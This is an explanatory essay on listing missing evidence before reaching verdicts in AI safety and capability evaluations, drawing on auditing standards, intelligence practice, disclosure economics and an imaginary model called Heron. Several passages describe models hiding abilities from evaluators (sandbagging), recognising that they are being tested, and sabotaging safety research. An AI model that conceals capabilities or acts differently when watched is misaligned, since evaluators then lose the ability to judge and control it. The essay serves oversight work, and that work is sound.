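# Declaring Missing Evidence Before Assessing an AI System

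## What it means to declare missing evidence first

A gap declaration is a list of the evidence that an evaluator of an AI system needs but does not have. The evaluator writes it before reaching a conclusion and links each missing item, or gap, to the claims that depend on it. The practice has no settled name, and few rules for AI require all of it, but parts of it appear in financial auditing, intelligence analysis and several proposals for reporting AI tests. Readers need the list because a verdict such as "this model is safe to release" is based on what the evaluator saw, and they cannot judge how far to trust it without knowing what the evaluator did not see.

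### Evaluators, developers and four kinds of assessment

The developer is the company that builds the AI system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes both companies that train models from scratch and those that significantly extend an existing model, for instance by giving it tools. The evaluator is whoever assesses the system, and may work inside or outside the developer. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, describes a two-stage process in which internal teams first assess what a model can do, then assess the measures meant to contain the risk, with third parties in a supporting role.

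One form of assessment is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. For example, the argument might be that a model failed tests for some dangerous ability, so it lacks that ability and is acceptable to release.

A developer uses a model card or system card to describe a model or product, its tests and its limits. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, covers the model's skill at software engineering and long agentic tasks, and reports tests of its safeguards, honesty and capacity for sabotage.

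An audit covers the organisation as well as the model. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims in order to give assurance that the stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, usually with some danger in mind. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual steps. The evaluator works out how a model could cause harm, designs stand-in tasks that require the same skills, tries to get the model to do them, and triggers some precaution if the model succeeds. Capability elicitation is the effort to get a model to show the most it can do. In many of these tests, another language model grades the answers. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (International Network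 for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) lists scale and consistency as advantages of this method.

These forms overlap in practice. A figure from a capability evaluation may appear in the system card and support a claim in a safety case, and an auditor may later check both. None of the four definitions requires anyone to say in advance what evidence is missing, though all of them allow it.

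### Three features

A gap declaration comes before the verdict, names the specific evidence that is missing, and states how its absence affects the verdict. Each of these features needs some defence, because many honest reports lack one or two of them.

The order matters because an evaluator who has already decided that a model is safe has a reason to treat missing evidence as minor. Brundage and colleagues make a parallel argument for pre-registration, which means fixing the questions, measures and success criteria before the results are known. They argue that it guards against conclusions that merely rationalise early findings. If the list is written early enough, someone can also still collect the missing evidence.

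*Known Unknowns*, a set of psychology experiments on confidence by Walters, Fernbach and colleagues, defines unknown evidence as a variable whose value the judge does not know and which, if known, should change the judge's confidence. The paper separates specific unknowns, such as whether the home team's injured quarterback will play, from general ones, such as how the two teams match up overall. The researchers say they do not know which kind helps calibration more, meaning the match between a person's stated confidence and how often their judgments prove right. The case for listing specific missing evidence therefore rests on its practical use rather than on this research, because a developer can answer a request for one named test but can do nothing with the remark that language models are poorly understood.

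Financial auditors have the most exact rules on how missing evidence affects a conclusion. Under *AS 3105* (2017), a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States, an auditor who lacks sufficient evidence may have to give a qualified opinion (the accounts are fair except for a named matter) or a disclaimer of opinion (no verdict). The standard forbids the phrase "except for the above-mentioned limitation on the scope of our audit" because the exception must concern the possible effect on the accounts, not the restriction itself. The auditor must instead except any adjustments that might have proved necessary had the auditor been able to examine, say, the records of a foreign affiliate. AS 3105 requires specific reasons and a stated effect, but it does not require a list of missing evidence in advance,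 and the explanation follows the opinion in the finished report.

### Origins in intelligence analysis

The closest precedent for declaring missing evidence first is a US intelligence directive that followed a failure. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued an estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes that used confidence levels without explaining them, and the analysis was wrong. According to a paper from the National Intelligence University, Congress ordered reviews in 2004 of whether intelligence products properly express uncertainty. In 2007, the paper says, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) instructed analysts to note information gaps and to link them "logically and consistently" to the confidence they placed in their judgments.

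The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) replaced that text with its *Analytic Standards* (2015), which it has since amended slightly. The US Intelligence Community presents the standards as a common foundation for training analysts. The duty now appears in several clauses. Agencies should "identify and address critical information gaps" and work with intelligence collectors to fill them. Analysts should count knowledge gaps among the causes of uncertainty and explain how the uncertainty affects the analysis. Where an assumption bridges a key gap, they should state the assumption and explain what follows if it is wrong. They should take account of known gaps, but they should not avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong.

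ICD 203 covers two of the three features, specific gaps and a stated effect, but not the order. The order appears in a rule that Colin Powell, then Secretary of State, gave a Senate committee. In *Intelligence Reform*, Powell (2004) recalled asking intelligence officers for years to "tell me what you know; tell me what you don't know", and only then to say what they thought most likely to happen. Powell still made the Iraq error despite this rule. Walters and colleagues point out that his speech to the UN Security Council in February 2003 laid out a persuasive series of facts, and argue that a balanced speech would also have set out what the administration did not know.

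The directive's 2007 text tied gaps to confidence levels but never defined the levels, so agencies settled on different criteria. Most products appear to default to "moderate", according to the National Intelligence University paper. If nearly every product is rated moderate, a gap has no visible effect on the confidence level. That is a good reason to attach each gap to a particular claim and say in words what the gap changes.

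### What a gap declaration is not

Several familiar kinds of statement look similar. Take an imaginary model, Heron, whose developer claims that it cannot break into a corporate network without expert help. Heron scored poorly on a set of intrusion tasks, but its training also teaches it to refuse harmful requests, and it refused some of the tasks outright. The same worry could appear in a report in any of these forms:

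| Kind of statement | Example |
|---|---|
| Limitations section | "We tested only the release version of Heron, and other versions may score differently." |
| List of assumptions | "We assume that Heron tried as hard as it could on the intrusion tasks." |
| Defeater | "Heron's low score may come from refusals, in which case it does not show inability." |
| General disclaimer | "No evaluation can rule out every risk, and Heron may behave in unexpected ways." |
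| Gap declaration | "We have no scores from Heron without its refusal training, and until we do we will not conclude that it cannot break into a corporate network." |

The limitations sentence is true and even fairly specific, but it usually comes after the verdict and doesn't change it. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which examines whether models acting as research assistants will sabotage safety research, has the typical layout of methods, then results, then limitations. A limitations section can contain every fact that a gap declaration would, but readers still have to work out for themselves which findings the limitations affect.

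Evaluators use assumptions to fill gaps in the evidence. ICD 203 defines assumptions as suppositions that frame or support an argument. The sentence about Heron's effort supports one by letting the evaluator infer a lack of ability from a low score. But a reader would not learn from that sentence that the assumption could be checked with an existing test. Barnett and Thiergart make the related demand that regulators require developers to publish and justify such assumptions.

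A defeater is a specific reason why a claim in a safety case, or the step that supports it, might be wrong. Gaps and defeaters often occur together, as they do with Heron, where the doubt about refusals remains because a test is missing. But one can occur without the other. If a second team had watched Heron break into a network, that result would be a defeater but not a gap.

The general disclaimer would be equally true of almost any model, so readers learn nothing about Heron from it. Despite the shared word, it is unlike an auditor's disclaimer of opinion, in which the auditor gives no opinion because evidence is missing.

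Some existing templates come closer. The report format that Brundage and colleagues propose includes a scope section that should list any exclusions and the reasons for them, such as a lack of resources or a denial of access. The template in *Audit Cards* (2025) calls for limitations and assumptions throughout, along with the level of access and the computing power, time and money available. An evaluator could include a gap declaration in either format, but neither, as described, requires the evaluator to state which claim each missing item would weaken.

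### Why the evidence is missing

Two gaps can look the same on paper and call for quite different responses, depending on how they came about.

Some missing evidence does not exist, and *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a mathematical account of one important case. Tests of behaviour can show that a model has an ability, but unless the model cooperates they cannot set an upper limit on what it can do. A model that notices every distinction its evaluator draws can behave exactly like a model that lacks the ability. Trying harder to draw out the ability does not remove the problem, but an evaluator who draws finer distinctions can. An evaluator of Heron who writes "more intrusion tests needed" has therefore misdescribed part of the gap, because no number of these tests can set an upper limit on the skill of an uncooperative model.

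Other evidence could have been obtained, but nobody looked for it because time or money ran out or the idea came up too late. The effect on a report can be hard to spot. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that readers may be unable to tell whether a low score reflects a weak model, weak elicitation or a failure to test the safeguards under pressure. Further work would often settle the question. This kind of gap is probably the least comfortable to admit, because the omission is the evaluator's own.

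Developers also withhold evidence. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments today rely on public information and public products. Developers sometimes have good reasons for withholding evidence, but the evaluator still lacks it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that details of the training data help an evaluator infer which dangerous abilities a model may have learned, but that disclosing them raises risks to security and intellectual property.

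Some evidence is missing only for the reader, because the evaluator has seen it but cannot publish it. It still belongs on the list, since the reader has to rely on the verdict. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a government department, advises evaluators in *What information should AI evaluators share?* to report uncertainty and limitations but withhold details that could enable misuse or ruin the test for later use. With a redaction statement, which says whether anyone removed information from a report and whether the conclusions depend on it, readers at least know about the gap. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) discussed the redactions in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

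The same review contains an example of spoiled evidence. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic concerned the alignment assessment, which looks for signs that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR thought that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, might have weakened the results. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had the same problem with Claude Opus 4.6. According to a statement reproduced in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, Apollo's preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model often said that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo judged that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further work. A report that mentioned only the absence of egregious misalignment would have sounded reassuring. Spoiled evidence is easy to overlook because the test still produces a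 result. Leaked test questions cause a similar problem, since a model's score means very little if the model has trained on the answers.

The auditing standard AS 3105 shows why evaluators should record the cause of missing evidence. Some evidence about a company's accounts cannot exist yet because it depends on future events, such as the outcome of a lawsuit. Its absence does not by itself count against the accounts, and the auditor judges by the evidence that is, or should be, available. If the evidence exists but management has withheld it, a qualified opinion or a disclaimer is appropriate, and the auditor ordinarily issues a disclaimer when the client imposes a significant restriction. AI evaluation has no comparably binding rule, but an evaluator who records the cause lets readers draw the same distinction.

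### Gaps the evaluator cannot see

A list of missing evidence can include only what its author thinks of. Walters and colleagues divide what the author overlooks into two groups, using the Iraq case as their example. An intelligence analyst may know that a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium but forget to ask whether Iraq has any. Walters and colleagues call this a retrievable unknown, because the analyst will probably remember it when asked what information is missing. For someone who has never heard that uranium matters, it is an unretrievable unknown, and asking will not help them think of it. In their experiments, they tested prompts that bring out retrievable unknowns, and they predict from their analysis that such a prompt will work only as far as the person has the expertise to answer it.

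An experienced evaluator who overlooked Heron's refusals needs only a reminder. A newcomer who doesn't know that refusal training can lower a test score needs a teacher, or a checklist written by somebody better informed. Introspection is no substitute. In *How can we know unknown unknowns?*, the psychologist Michael Smithson argues that nobody can coherently claim a current unknown unknown of their own, because they must already be aware of it to name it. Other people have to point it out, and they are more likely to manage this if they know different things. Smithson also distinguishes matters we have never considered from false convictions, where we wrongly believe that we already know. An evaluator who is wrongly sure that Heron performed as well as it could has a false conviction, and will see no missing evidence to declare.

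A gap declaration partly reflects what its author knows. A novice may list few gaps because they know too little to notice more, and a second reader from another specialism will often improve the list more than another hour of work by the first author.

### The parts of a usable entry

An entry that others can act on specifies what evidence is missing, which claim depends on it, in which direction it could change the conclusion, why it is missing, and what would supply it.

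People tend to leave out how the missing evidence would change the assessment if it arrived. If it would change nothing, the item is not a gap and should come off the list. INESIA, France's national institute for AI evaluation, gives similar advice for planning tests on a tight budget. According to UK AISI's summary, evaluators should first establish which results would change the next step. The direction of the possible change matters as well. Missing evidence can often move an assessment either way, but in capability testing it frequently cannot, because better elicitation may reveal an ability that earlier tests missed but will never erase one that the model has already shown.

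Suppose that Heron attempted 40 intrusion tasks, solved 5 and refused 14, and that the developer's claim allows for no more than 10 solved. A good entry would read:

> We do not have scores on the 40 intrusion tasks from a version of Heron without refusal training. The claim that "Heron cannot break into a corporate network without expert help" depends on them, and they can only weaken it. The release version scored 5 and refused 14 tasks. If Heron can solve those 14, its score rises to 19, well past the limit of 10. Until we have the missing scores, we will say only that the release version did not pass the limit. The developer declined to share the version without refusal training, citing the risk of theft. We could get the scores through one week of access on the developer's own computers, or by watching the developer's staff run the tasks.

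And a useless one, for the same gap:

> Our access to the model was limited in some respects, which may have affected the results. Further testing would be valuable.

Everything in the second version is true, but it would fit nearly any outside evaluation. It omits that the missing scores could reverse the main finding, and that the developer could settle the question by allowing a week of supervised access. The first version took the evaluator perhaps half an hour longer to write, mostly to work out that the missing scores could reverse the finding, since 5 plus 14 is more than 10.

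## How a gap should change the conclusion

The argument for listing gaps before the verdict has four premises: evaluators neglect missing evidence, they can name much of it when asked, they bend the list to fit the verdict if they write it afterward, and readers use the list. These premises are plausible but not well established. Even someone who accepts them still has to work out how far a particular gap should change a particular conclusion.

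### Why list gaps first

Evaluators tend to think about the test results they have and overlook the tests nobody ran. Walters and colleagues found a similar pattern among students and members of an online panel, who became less overconfident about trivia answers after writing down what they did not know. Professional evaluators may be different, because they talk about weak elicitation constantly and may already have lowered their confidence to allow for it. Listing it as a gap could then lead them to discount it twice. They can manage this risk by writing down their confidence as a figure, together with what went into it. An evaluator who cannot say whether their confidence already allows for weak elicitation has probably not allowed for it in any definite way.

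Prompting helps only with gaps the evaluator can recognise, and readers can easily mistake a list of those for a complete one. Eight minor entries about sample sizes might reassure a reader more than no list would, even when the gap that matters is not among them. Barnett and Thiergart describe their list of ten assumptions behind AI evaluations as non-exhaustive, which is honest, but readers still can't tell how much is missing. A partial list is still useful because gaps in capability testing mostly hide ability, so allowing for one usually improves the estimate even if others remain.

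The claim that the list must come before the verdict is plausible but has the least evidence behind it. Walters and colleagues asked people to list unknowns before stating their confidence, but did not compare this with listing them afterwards. A practical objection is that evaluators discover many gaps during the work. In the imaginary Heron evaluation, nobody knew the model would refuse 14 of the intrusion tasks until it did, so a list written on the first day would have lacked its most important entry.

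Evaluators should keep the list of missing evidence open, dating each entry, adding new ones freely, and giving a reason before removing any. Dating entries can't stop a determined evaluator from privately reaching a verdict before writing anything, but an early list at least leaves time to fill the gaps.

It is also doubtful that readers will act on the list. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) set up a simple game in which senders could disclose private information or withhold it. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about the silence unless they had repeated feedback. The experiment tested silence rather than lists, and its result could support either conclusion about lists. Readers who fail to notice a silence may do better when somebody points it out, but readers that inattentive may not get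 as far as the list. The safest course is to state the gap's effect in the verdict itself, so that a reader who stops after one sentence still sees it. For example, the verdict could be "Heron failed the intrusion test, but we do not know whether the test would have caught a dangerous model."

A more basic objection is that a list of gaps contains no evidence about the model. Writing the list changes neither Heron's capabilities nor the test results, so it shouldn't change the conclusion either. The objection holds for an ideal reasoner, who would already have weighed every way elicitation might have gone wrong and would learn nothing by writing the possibilities down.

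Evaluators often reach their estimate as though the gap did not exist. Walters and colleagues illustrate this with Saddam Hussein's reluctance to cooperate with weapons inspectors. An analyst who noticed that nobody knew his motive would have learned nothing new about Iraq, but should have become less confident on realising that something critical was missing.

### A worked example

The size of the correction depends on the probabilities involved. Suppose that Heron's developer runs the intrusion test itself and reports only the reassuring result that Heron failed, meaning it solved too few tasks to cause concern. Before the test, the evaluator put the chance that Heron has the dangerous capability at 20%. A safe model fails the test 95% of the time. A dangerous one fails 10% of the time if elicitation was good and 60% if it was poor, perhaps because the model refused tasks it could have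 solved. The developer has not yet told the evaluator anything about the elicitation.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models like Heron, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe. Of the safe models, 760 will fail the test. How many dangerous models also fail depends on the elicitation.

| Elicitation | Dangerous models that fail | Safe models that fail | Chance that a model which failed is dangerous |
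|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 20 of 200 | 760 of 800 | 20 / 780 = 2.6% |
| Poor | 120 of 200 | 760 of 800 | 120 / 880 = 13.6% |
| Good or poor, equally likely | 70 of 200 | 760 of 800 | 70 / 830 = 8.4% |

This calculation applies Bayes' rule using whole numbers. If a dangerous model fails with probability *f*, the chance that Heron is dangerous after a failed test is 0.2*f* / (0.2*f* + 0.76). The 8.4% figure is slightly above the midpoint of the other two because a failed test is weak evidence that the elicitation was poor.

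An evaluator who never thought about elicitation would in effect assume it was good and report 2.6%. After listing the gap, the same evaluator should report 8.4%, despite having learned nothing new about Heron.

Whether the gap matters depends on the decision. If the developer's policy allows release only when the chance of the dangerous capability is below 5%, Heron qualifies with good elicitation but not with poor elicitation, so the decision depends on which it was. A failed test would bring the chance under 5% only if the evaluator had been more than 80% sure, before seeing the result, that the elicitation was good. Asking the developer is also well worthwhile, since there is about a 47% chance that the answer will lower the figure to 2.6% and clear the model. If the threshold were 20% instead, every figure in the table would be below it, and Heron could be released whether the elicitation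 was good or poor. The gap would still affect the estimate, but the release should not be delayed to fill it.

All these numbers are invented. Real evaluators seldom know how often a dangerous model would fail a given test, because to measure that they would need models they already knew to be dangerous. The starting figure of 20% is even less certain, but an evaluator can check how much the conclusion depends on it. With the same failure rates and a 5% threshold, whether Heron passes depends on the quality of the elicitation for any starting chance between about 8% and 33%. Below that range Heron passes even if the elicitation was poor, and above it Heron is held back even if the elicitation was good. Two evaluators who start from 10% and 30% can therefore agree that they need to find out how good the elicitation was, even though they disagree a good deal about Heron.

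### When the developer withholds the evidence

So far the evaluator does not know how the elicitation went. If they ask and the developer declines to answer, the refusal can itself be evidence. Suppose developers decline 80% of the time when elicitation was poor and 20% of the time when it was good. Then four out of five refusals come from poor elicitation. Among models whose developers decline, dangerous ones fail the test half the time (0.8 × 60% plus 0.2 × 10%). That is 100 of the 200, so the chance that Heron is dangerous rises from 8.4% to 100 / 860, or 11.6%.

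Economists have a more drastic version of this argument. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller of boxes that each hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller may keep quiet but may not lie. If the label promises at least six apples, the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer should expect an empty box. Sellers know buyers reason like this, so they do best to disclose everything. Economists call this result "unraveling". The best seller discloses to stand out, the second best is then the best of those still silent and has the same reason to disclose, and so on down to the worst.

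Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves much the same thing for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he will choose another report only if it leaves the buyer's estimate of the product at least as high as the full data would. But a buyer who understands the salesman's motives will not overestimate the product on average. Since the estimates are never too low, and are not too high on average, they are never too high, and the salesman gains nothing by concealing data. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

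In Heron's case, the argument is that a developer with good elicitation would say so, because disclosing it would cut the figure from 8.4% to 2.6%. Only developers with poor elicitation would then have a reason to keep quiet, so the evaluator should treat silence as proof of poor elicitation and report 13.6%.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few data points. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, so the buyer should assume that everything unreported is no better than the worst reported result. That seems a reasonable way to read a developer's hand-picked test scores, provided the scores are comparable.

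Both proofs assume that communication is free and that the buyer can detect concealment, conditions that AI evaluation often fails to meet. Milgrom notes that the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." An evaluator usually can't verify that about a developer, but a gap declaration brings the situation a little closer to the model. Missing elicitation records are easy to overlook in a long report, but if the evaluator asked for them at the start, everyone can see that they never arrived.

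*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind the unraveling result and reviews what happens when they fail. Several of these failures have obvious counterparts in AI assessment.

A seller may be silent because it doesn't have the information. A developer that kept poor records of its elicitation has nothing to disclose, which reflects badly on it but is different from hiding a bad result. Disclosure may also take a lot of time or money, in which case only sellers above some level of quality bother, and the silent group includes many that are average. In Grossman's example, a doctor would have to give a patient four years of medical training to explain their work on ulcers. It would be much easier for the doctor to say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", but nobody could check it. Nobody could check a developer's claim that it used "state-of-the-art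 elicitation" either.

Sellers with good results sometimes keep quiet too. Dranove and Jin describe a seller who scores well today but fears having to disclose again next year, when the score may be lower. They also point to cigarette makers, who all avoided discussing long-term harm, even those with less harmful cigarettes, because the subject was bad for the whole industry. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) considers firms that are unsure what their audience wants. An AI developer could be in that position, since a detailed account of how its staff got Heron to attack a network might please a regulator but alarm a customer.

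In AI, the most important innocent reasons for silence are security and trade secrets. If a developer would withhold its elicitation methods whether or not they were good, its silence isn't evidence either way and the figure stays at 8.4%. Silence can even be evidence of good elicitation, because the most effective methods are the ones most worth hiding. If the developer kept quiet 80% of the time when its elicitation was good and 20% of the time when it was poor, its silence would lower the figure to 5%.

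So before applying the apple-box rule, an evaluator should judge why this developer is keeping quiet. Its past conduct is probably the best guide. A developer that published its elicitation methods for three earlier models and stopped at the fourth gives more cause for suspicion than one that has never published any. The evaluator can also offer to read the records in confidence. This removes most of the security objection, so a developer that still refuses has a weaker excuse. Better still, before anyone knows the results, the two sides can agree on what the developer will share, because the developer cannot yet tell which details will be embarrassing.

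### Choosing a response

The mildest way for an evaluator to reflect an unfilled gap in the conclusion is to narrow the claim. Barnett and Thiergart recommend this where a developer has not justified the assumptions behind its tests. They argue that the tests may still be worth running, but that nobody should infer anything about the model's capabilities beyond those specific tests. For Heron, the narrow claim would be that the version tested solved few of these 40 tasks. That claim would be easy to defend, but the people deciding on release wanted to know about corporate networks, and they will tend to read it as a claim about those networks unless the evaluator tells them outright that it isn't one.

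Giving a range lets readers see whether the gap could affect a decision. If the estimate is "between 2.6% and 13.6%, depending on how good the elicitation was", they can see that a 5% threshold falls inside the range and a 20% threshold does not. Evaluators of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, gave a range of estimates. A range is a good choice when there is no sensible basis for saying which end is more likely, but a developer keen to release Heron can quote the lower figure while a critic quotes the higher one.

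An evaluator who is willing to weight the possibilities can lower their confidence and report a single figure, such as 8.4%. Decision-makers like single figures, but this one doesn't show that a straight answer from the developer would move it to either 2.6% or 13.6%, so the evaluator should mention the gap beside it. Lower confidence in Heron's test moves the estimate towards the evaluator's starting figure of 20%, not towards 50%, and disregarding the test completely would take it all the way back.

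Assuming the worst is attractive when precautions are easy to take. The evaluator reports 13.6% and the developer acts on it, much as some developers apply stricter safeguards when they cannot rule out that a model has crossed a danger threshold. The approach also puts the burden on the developer, who holds the missing evidence and can lower the figure only by supplying it. However, the worst case is not always clear. The 13.6% figure allows for clumsy elicitation. If a dangerous model recognised the test and hid its ability every time, it would always fail, and the figure would be 20.8%. That is slightly higher than before the test, because safe models occasionally pass by luck and this one never would.

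If assessors assume the worst possible value for every admitted gap, developers will have a reason not to look for gaps, and evaluators they pay may feel some pressure not to find them. Dranove and Jin report a similar theoretical result, that compulsory disclosure can lead sellers to gather less information. For example, a drug company that must publish everything it finds may run fewer studies of side effects.

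Barnett and Thiergart would go further and let regulators stop development if a developer does not list its assumptions or justifies them inadequately. They also say that many of these assumptions cannot currently be well justified. For misuse by outsiders, an evaluator might justify the claim of adequate elicitation by testing a version of the model without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. For a model acting on its own, they see no clear way to justify that claim at present. Taken at face value, their rule would halt much frontier development. They may think that is the right outcome, but it shows how much depends on whether a gap leads an assessor to assume the worst or only to narrow the claim.

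Finally, the evaluator can decline to conclude. This is right when the range is so wide that any verdict would be a guess, and it is more honest than a verdict so heavily qualified that it is meaningless. But if the developer is free to release Heron unless somebody objects, declining to conclude in practice lets the release go ahead. An evaluator in that position should at least say what evidence would have allowed a verdict and what they would advise the developer to do in the meantime.

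The evaluator should usually start by comparing the range of possible results with the threshold. If the whole range lies on one side, the evaluator can give a firm verdict and mention the gap in a sentence. If the threshold falls inside the range, an unconditional verdict either way is unjustified.

### The auditors' rule

Financial auditors have less freedom to choose. They follow the international standard ISA 705, which South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, publishes as *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*. Ireland's regulator, IAASA, has adopted a version with the same core rules, *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), for accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. An auditor who cannot get sufficient evidence must ask whether any undetected errors could be material, meaning large enough to matter to someone relying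 on the accounts, and whether they could also be pervasive.

| The auditor's problem | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts contain errors | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| Evidence is missing | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

An effect is pervasive if the auditor judges that it is not confined to particular items in the accounts, or that the items it is confined to could make up a substantial proportion of the whole. An effect on the accompanying disclosures is pervasive if those disclosures are fundamental to understanding the accounts.

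The distinction also applies to AI. Suppose Heron's developer makes claims about hacking, biological weapons and several other dangers. If refusals invalidated only the intrusion test, the evaluator can stand by the rest of the report and make an exception for hacking. If Heron's refusal training affected every test, an exception for hacking would badly understate the problem, and the evaluator should decline to give an overall verdict.

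Missing evidence never leads to an adverse opinion, in which the auditor says the accounts are wrong, because that requires sufficient evidence of errors. By the same logic, an evaluator who lacks elicitation records may refuse to call Heron safe but has not shown that it is dangerous. The rule also depends on the possible effects of undetected errors, whether or not the auditor thinks they are likely. An auditor looking at Heron would pay more attention to the 13.6% than to the 8.4%. This is closer to assuming the worst than to averaging, although the auditor withholds assurance rather than putting a number on the risk.

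ISA 705 has a separate procedure for evidence that management withholds. The auditor first asks management to lift the restriction. If it refuses, the auditor normally tells the company's board and looks for another way to get the evidence. If another procedure works, there is no limitation to report. An AI evaluator might be in this position if they cannot have a copy of Heron without its refusal training but can watch the developer's staff run the tasks on that version. If the auditor still cannot get the evidence and the possible effects are material and pervasive, the auditor must withdraw from the audit where that is practicable and lawful, and otherwise disclaim an opinion. Under the standard, restrictions imposed by management may also affect the auditor's assessment of the risk of fraud, though a refusal is not treated as proof of it.

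In extremely rare cases, an auditor must disclaim an opinion despite having enough evidence about each of several uncertainties, because the uncertainties might interact. Interaction is probably less rare in AI testing, where one weakness can affect many tests. Suppose that Heron fails two intrusion tests instead of one, and that good and poor elicitation are again equally likely. An evaluator who treats the quality of elicitation in each test as independent will put the chance that Heron is dangerous at 3.3%. But if the same team used the same methods both times, elicitation was either good in both tests or poor in both. The second test then provides less reassurance, and the correct figure is 4.9%.

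The standard is also strict about wording. As under the American standard AS 3105, an exception for missing evidence must concern the possible effects on the accounts, and the auditor must give reasons. Phrases such as "subject to" are not "sufficiently clear or forceful". Unless the law requires it, an auditor who disclaims an opinion may not discuss other key matters from the audit, because this could make the accounts seem more credible than they are. An AI report would mislead readers in much the same way if it declined to conclude whether Heron was dangerous but then described its good behaviour in other tests for thirty pages.

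ISA 705 requires some notice before the auditor's opinion is issued, though it doesn't require an advance list of missing evidence either. An auditor who expects to modify an opinion must tell the board why and show it the proposed wording, which gives the board a chance to supply more information. Heron's evaluator could similarly send the developer the sentence "we cannot conclude that Heron is safe to release" a week before publication, while the developer still has time to give access to the elicitation records.

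## Whether listing unknowns improves calibration

Researchers usually measure calibration by asking people many questions with known answers and comparing their stated confidence with the share they get right. Someone who reports an average confidence of 70% and gets 60% right is overconfident by 10 percentage points. Walters and colleagues used this method to test the idea behind gap declarations, that people neglect missing evidence and judge better once they have named some of it. Their three studies, which all used trivia questions, support the idea, though less firmly than the paper's abstract suggests.

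### Three trivia studies

In Study 1, 134 students at the University of Colorado Boulder answered ten questions with two possible answers, such as whether Andrew Jackson or Franklin Pierce became president first. After each one they gave the probability, from 50% to 100%, that they were right. For three questions they also listed their reasons for being more or less confident, and later rated how much each reason concerned something they knew or didn't know. One student reasoned that the best presidents came first and Jackson was one of the best, which counted as known. Another wrote that they knew too little about Jackson to place him in time.

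On those three questions the students were 67.4% confident and 62.2% correct, so they were overconfident by 5.2 points. Students who thought more about unknowns were less overconfident, by about 3.8 points for each step towards "unknown" on the seven-point scale, although the 95% confidence interval was wide (0.2 to 7.4). The researchers acknowledge that the cause could run the other way, because students who already felt unsure may have mentioned more unknowns.

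They therefore ran two experiments in which they told people what to write. The 254 participants in Study 2, recruited at the University of California, Los Angeles, answered eight four-option questions. One group had no prompt. Another wrote two reasons why an answer they had rejected might be right, an older technique called "consider the alternative". The third wrote "two pieces of missing information or two unknown factors" that would have helped them choose. For example, someone asked which of four cars had the largest engine might write that they did not know whether a Lancer was a sedan or an SUV. Two participants, drawn at random, could win up to $212 for correct answers and accurate probabilities, so everyone had a reason to be honest.

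Study 3 used an online panel and 20 two-option questions. The researchers drew the questions at random in case those in Study 2 had been unusually tricky. Each person answered ten questions without a prompt and then ten with one of the two prompts. Of 270 recruits, one did not finish and 19 withdrew their data, which left 250.

| Study and prompt | Confidence (%) | Correct (%) | Overconfidence (points) |
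|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no prompt | 61.1 | 37.6 | 23.5 |
| Study 2, consider the alternative | 61.4 | 44.2 | 17.2 |
| Study 2, list unknowns | 56.8 | 41.3 | 15.5 |
| Study 3, before considering the alternative | 68.0 | 63.5 | 4.5 |
| Study 3, while considering the alternative | 66.0 | 62.6 | 3.4 |
| Study 3, before listing unknowns | 67.8 | 62.3 | 5.5 |
| Study 3, while listing unknowns | 62.8 | 62.0 | 0.8 |

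Listing two unknowns reduced overconfidence in both experiments. It almost disappeared in Study 3, but in Study 2, where the questions were harder, people were still overconfident by 15.5 points.

A prompt that lowered confidence on every topic would reduce overconfidence on some and cause underconfidence on others. Walters and colleagues therefore split the Study 3 questions by topic, using the other group's unprompted answers to decide which topics people were overconfident about. On those topics (the order of presidents, calories in food, calories in drinks and atomic weights), listing unknowns cut overconfidence from 15.3 to 6.8 points. On the other five, which included state populations and fuel economy, people were already underconfident by 2.6 points and ended up underconfident by 3.9, a change small enough to be due to chance.

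### How much weight the results can bear

The most attractive finding for AI evaluators is that listing unknowns lowers confidence only where it should, but this is also the least secure finding. It depends on the difference between an 8.5-point reduction on the overconfident topics and a 1.3-point reduction on the rest, which has a p-value of .063. If the prompt lowered confidence equally on every topic, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off. The figures are also compatible with a five-point reduction on every topic, which falls within both 95% confidence intervals: 3.2 to 13.9 points for the overconfident topics and −4.0 to 6.2 for the others.

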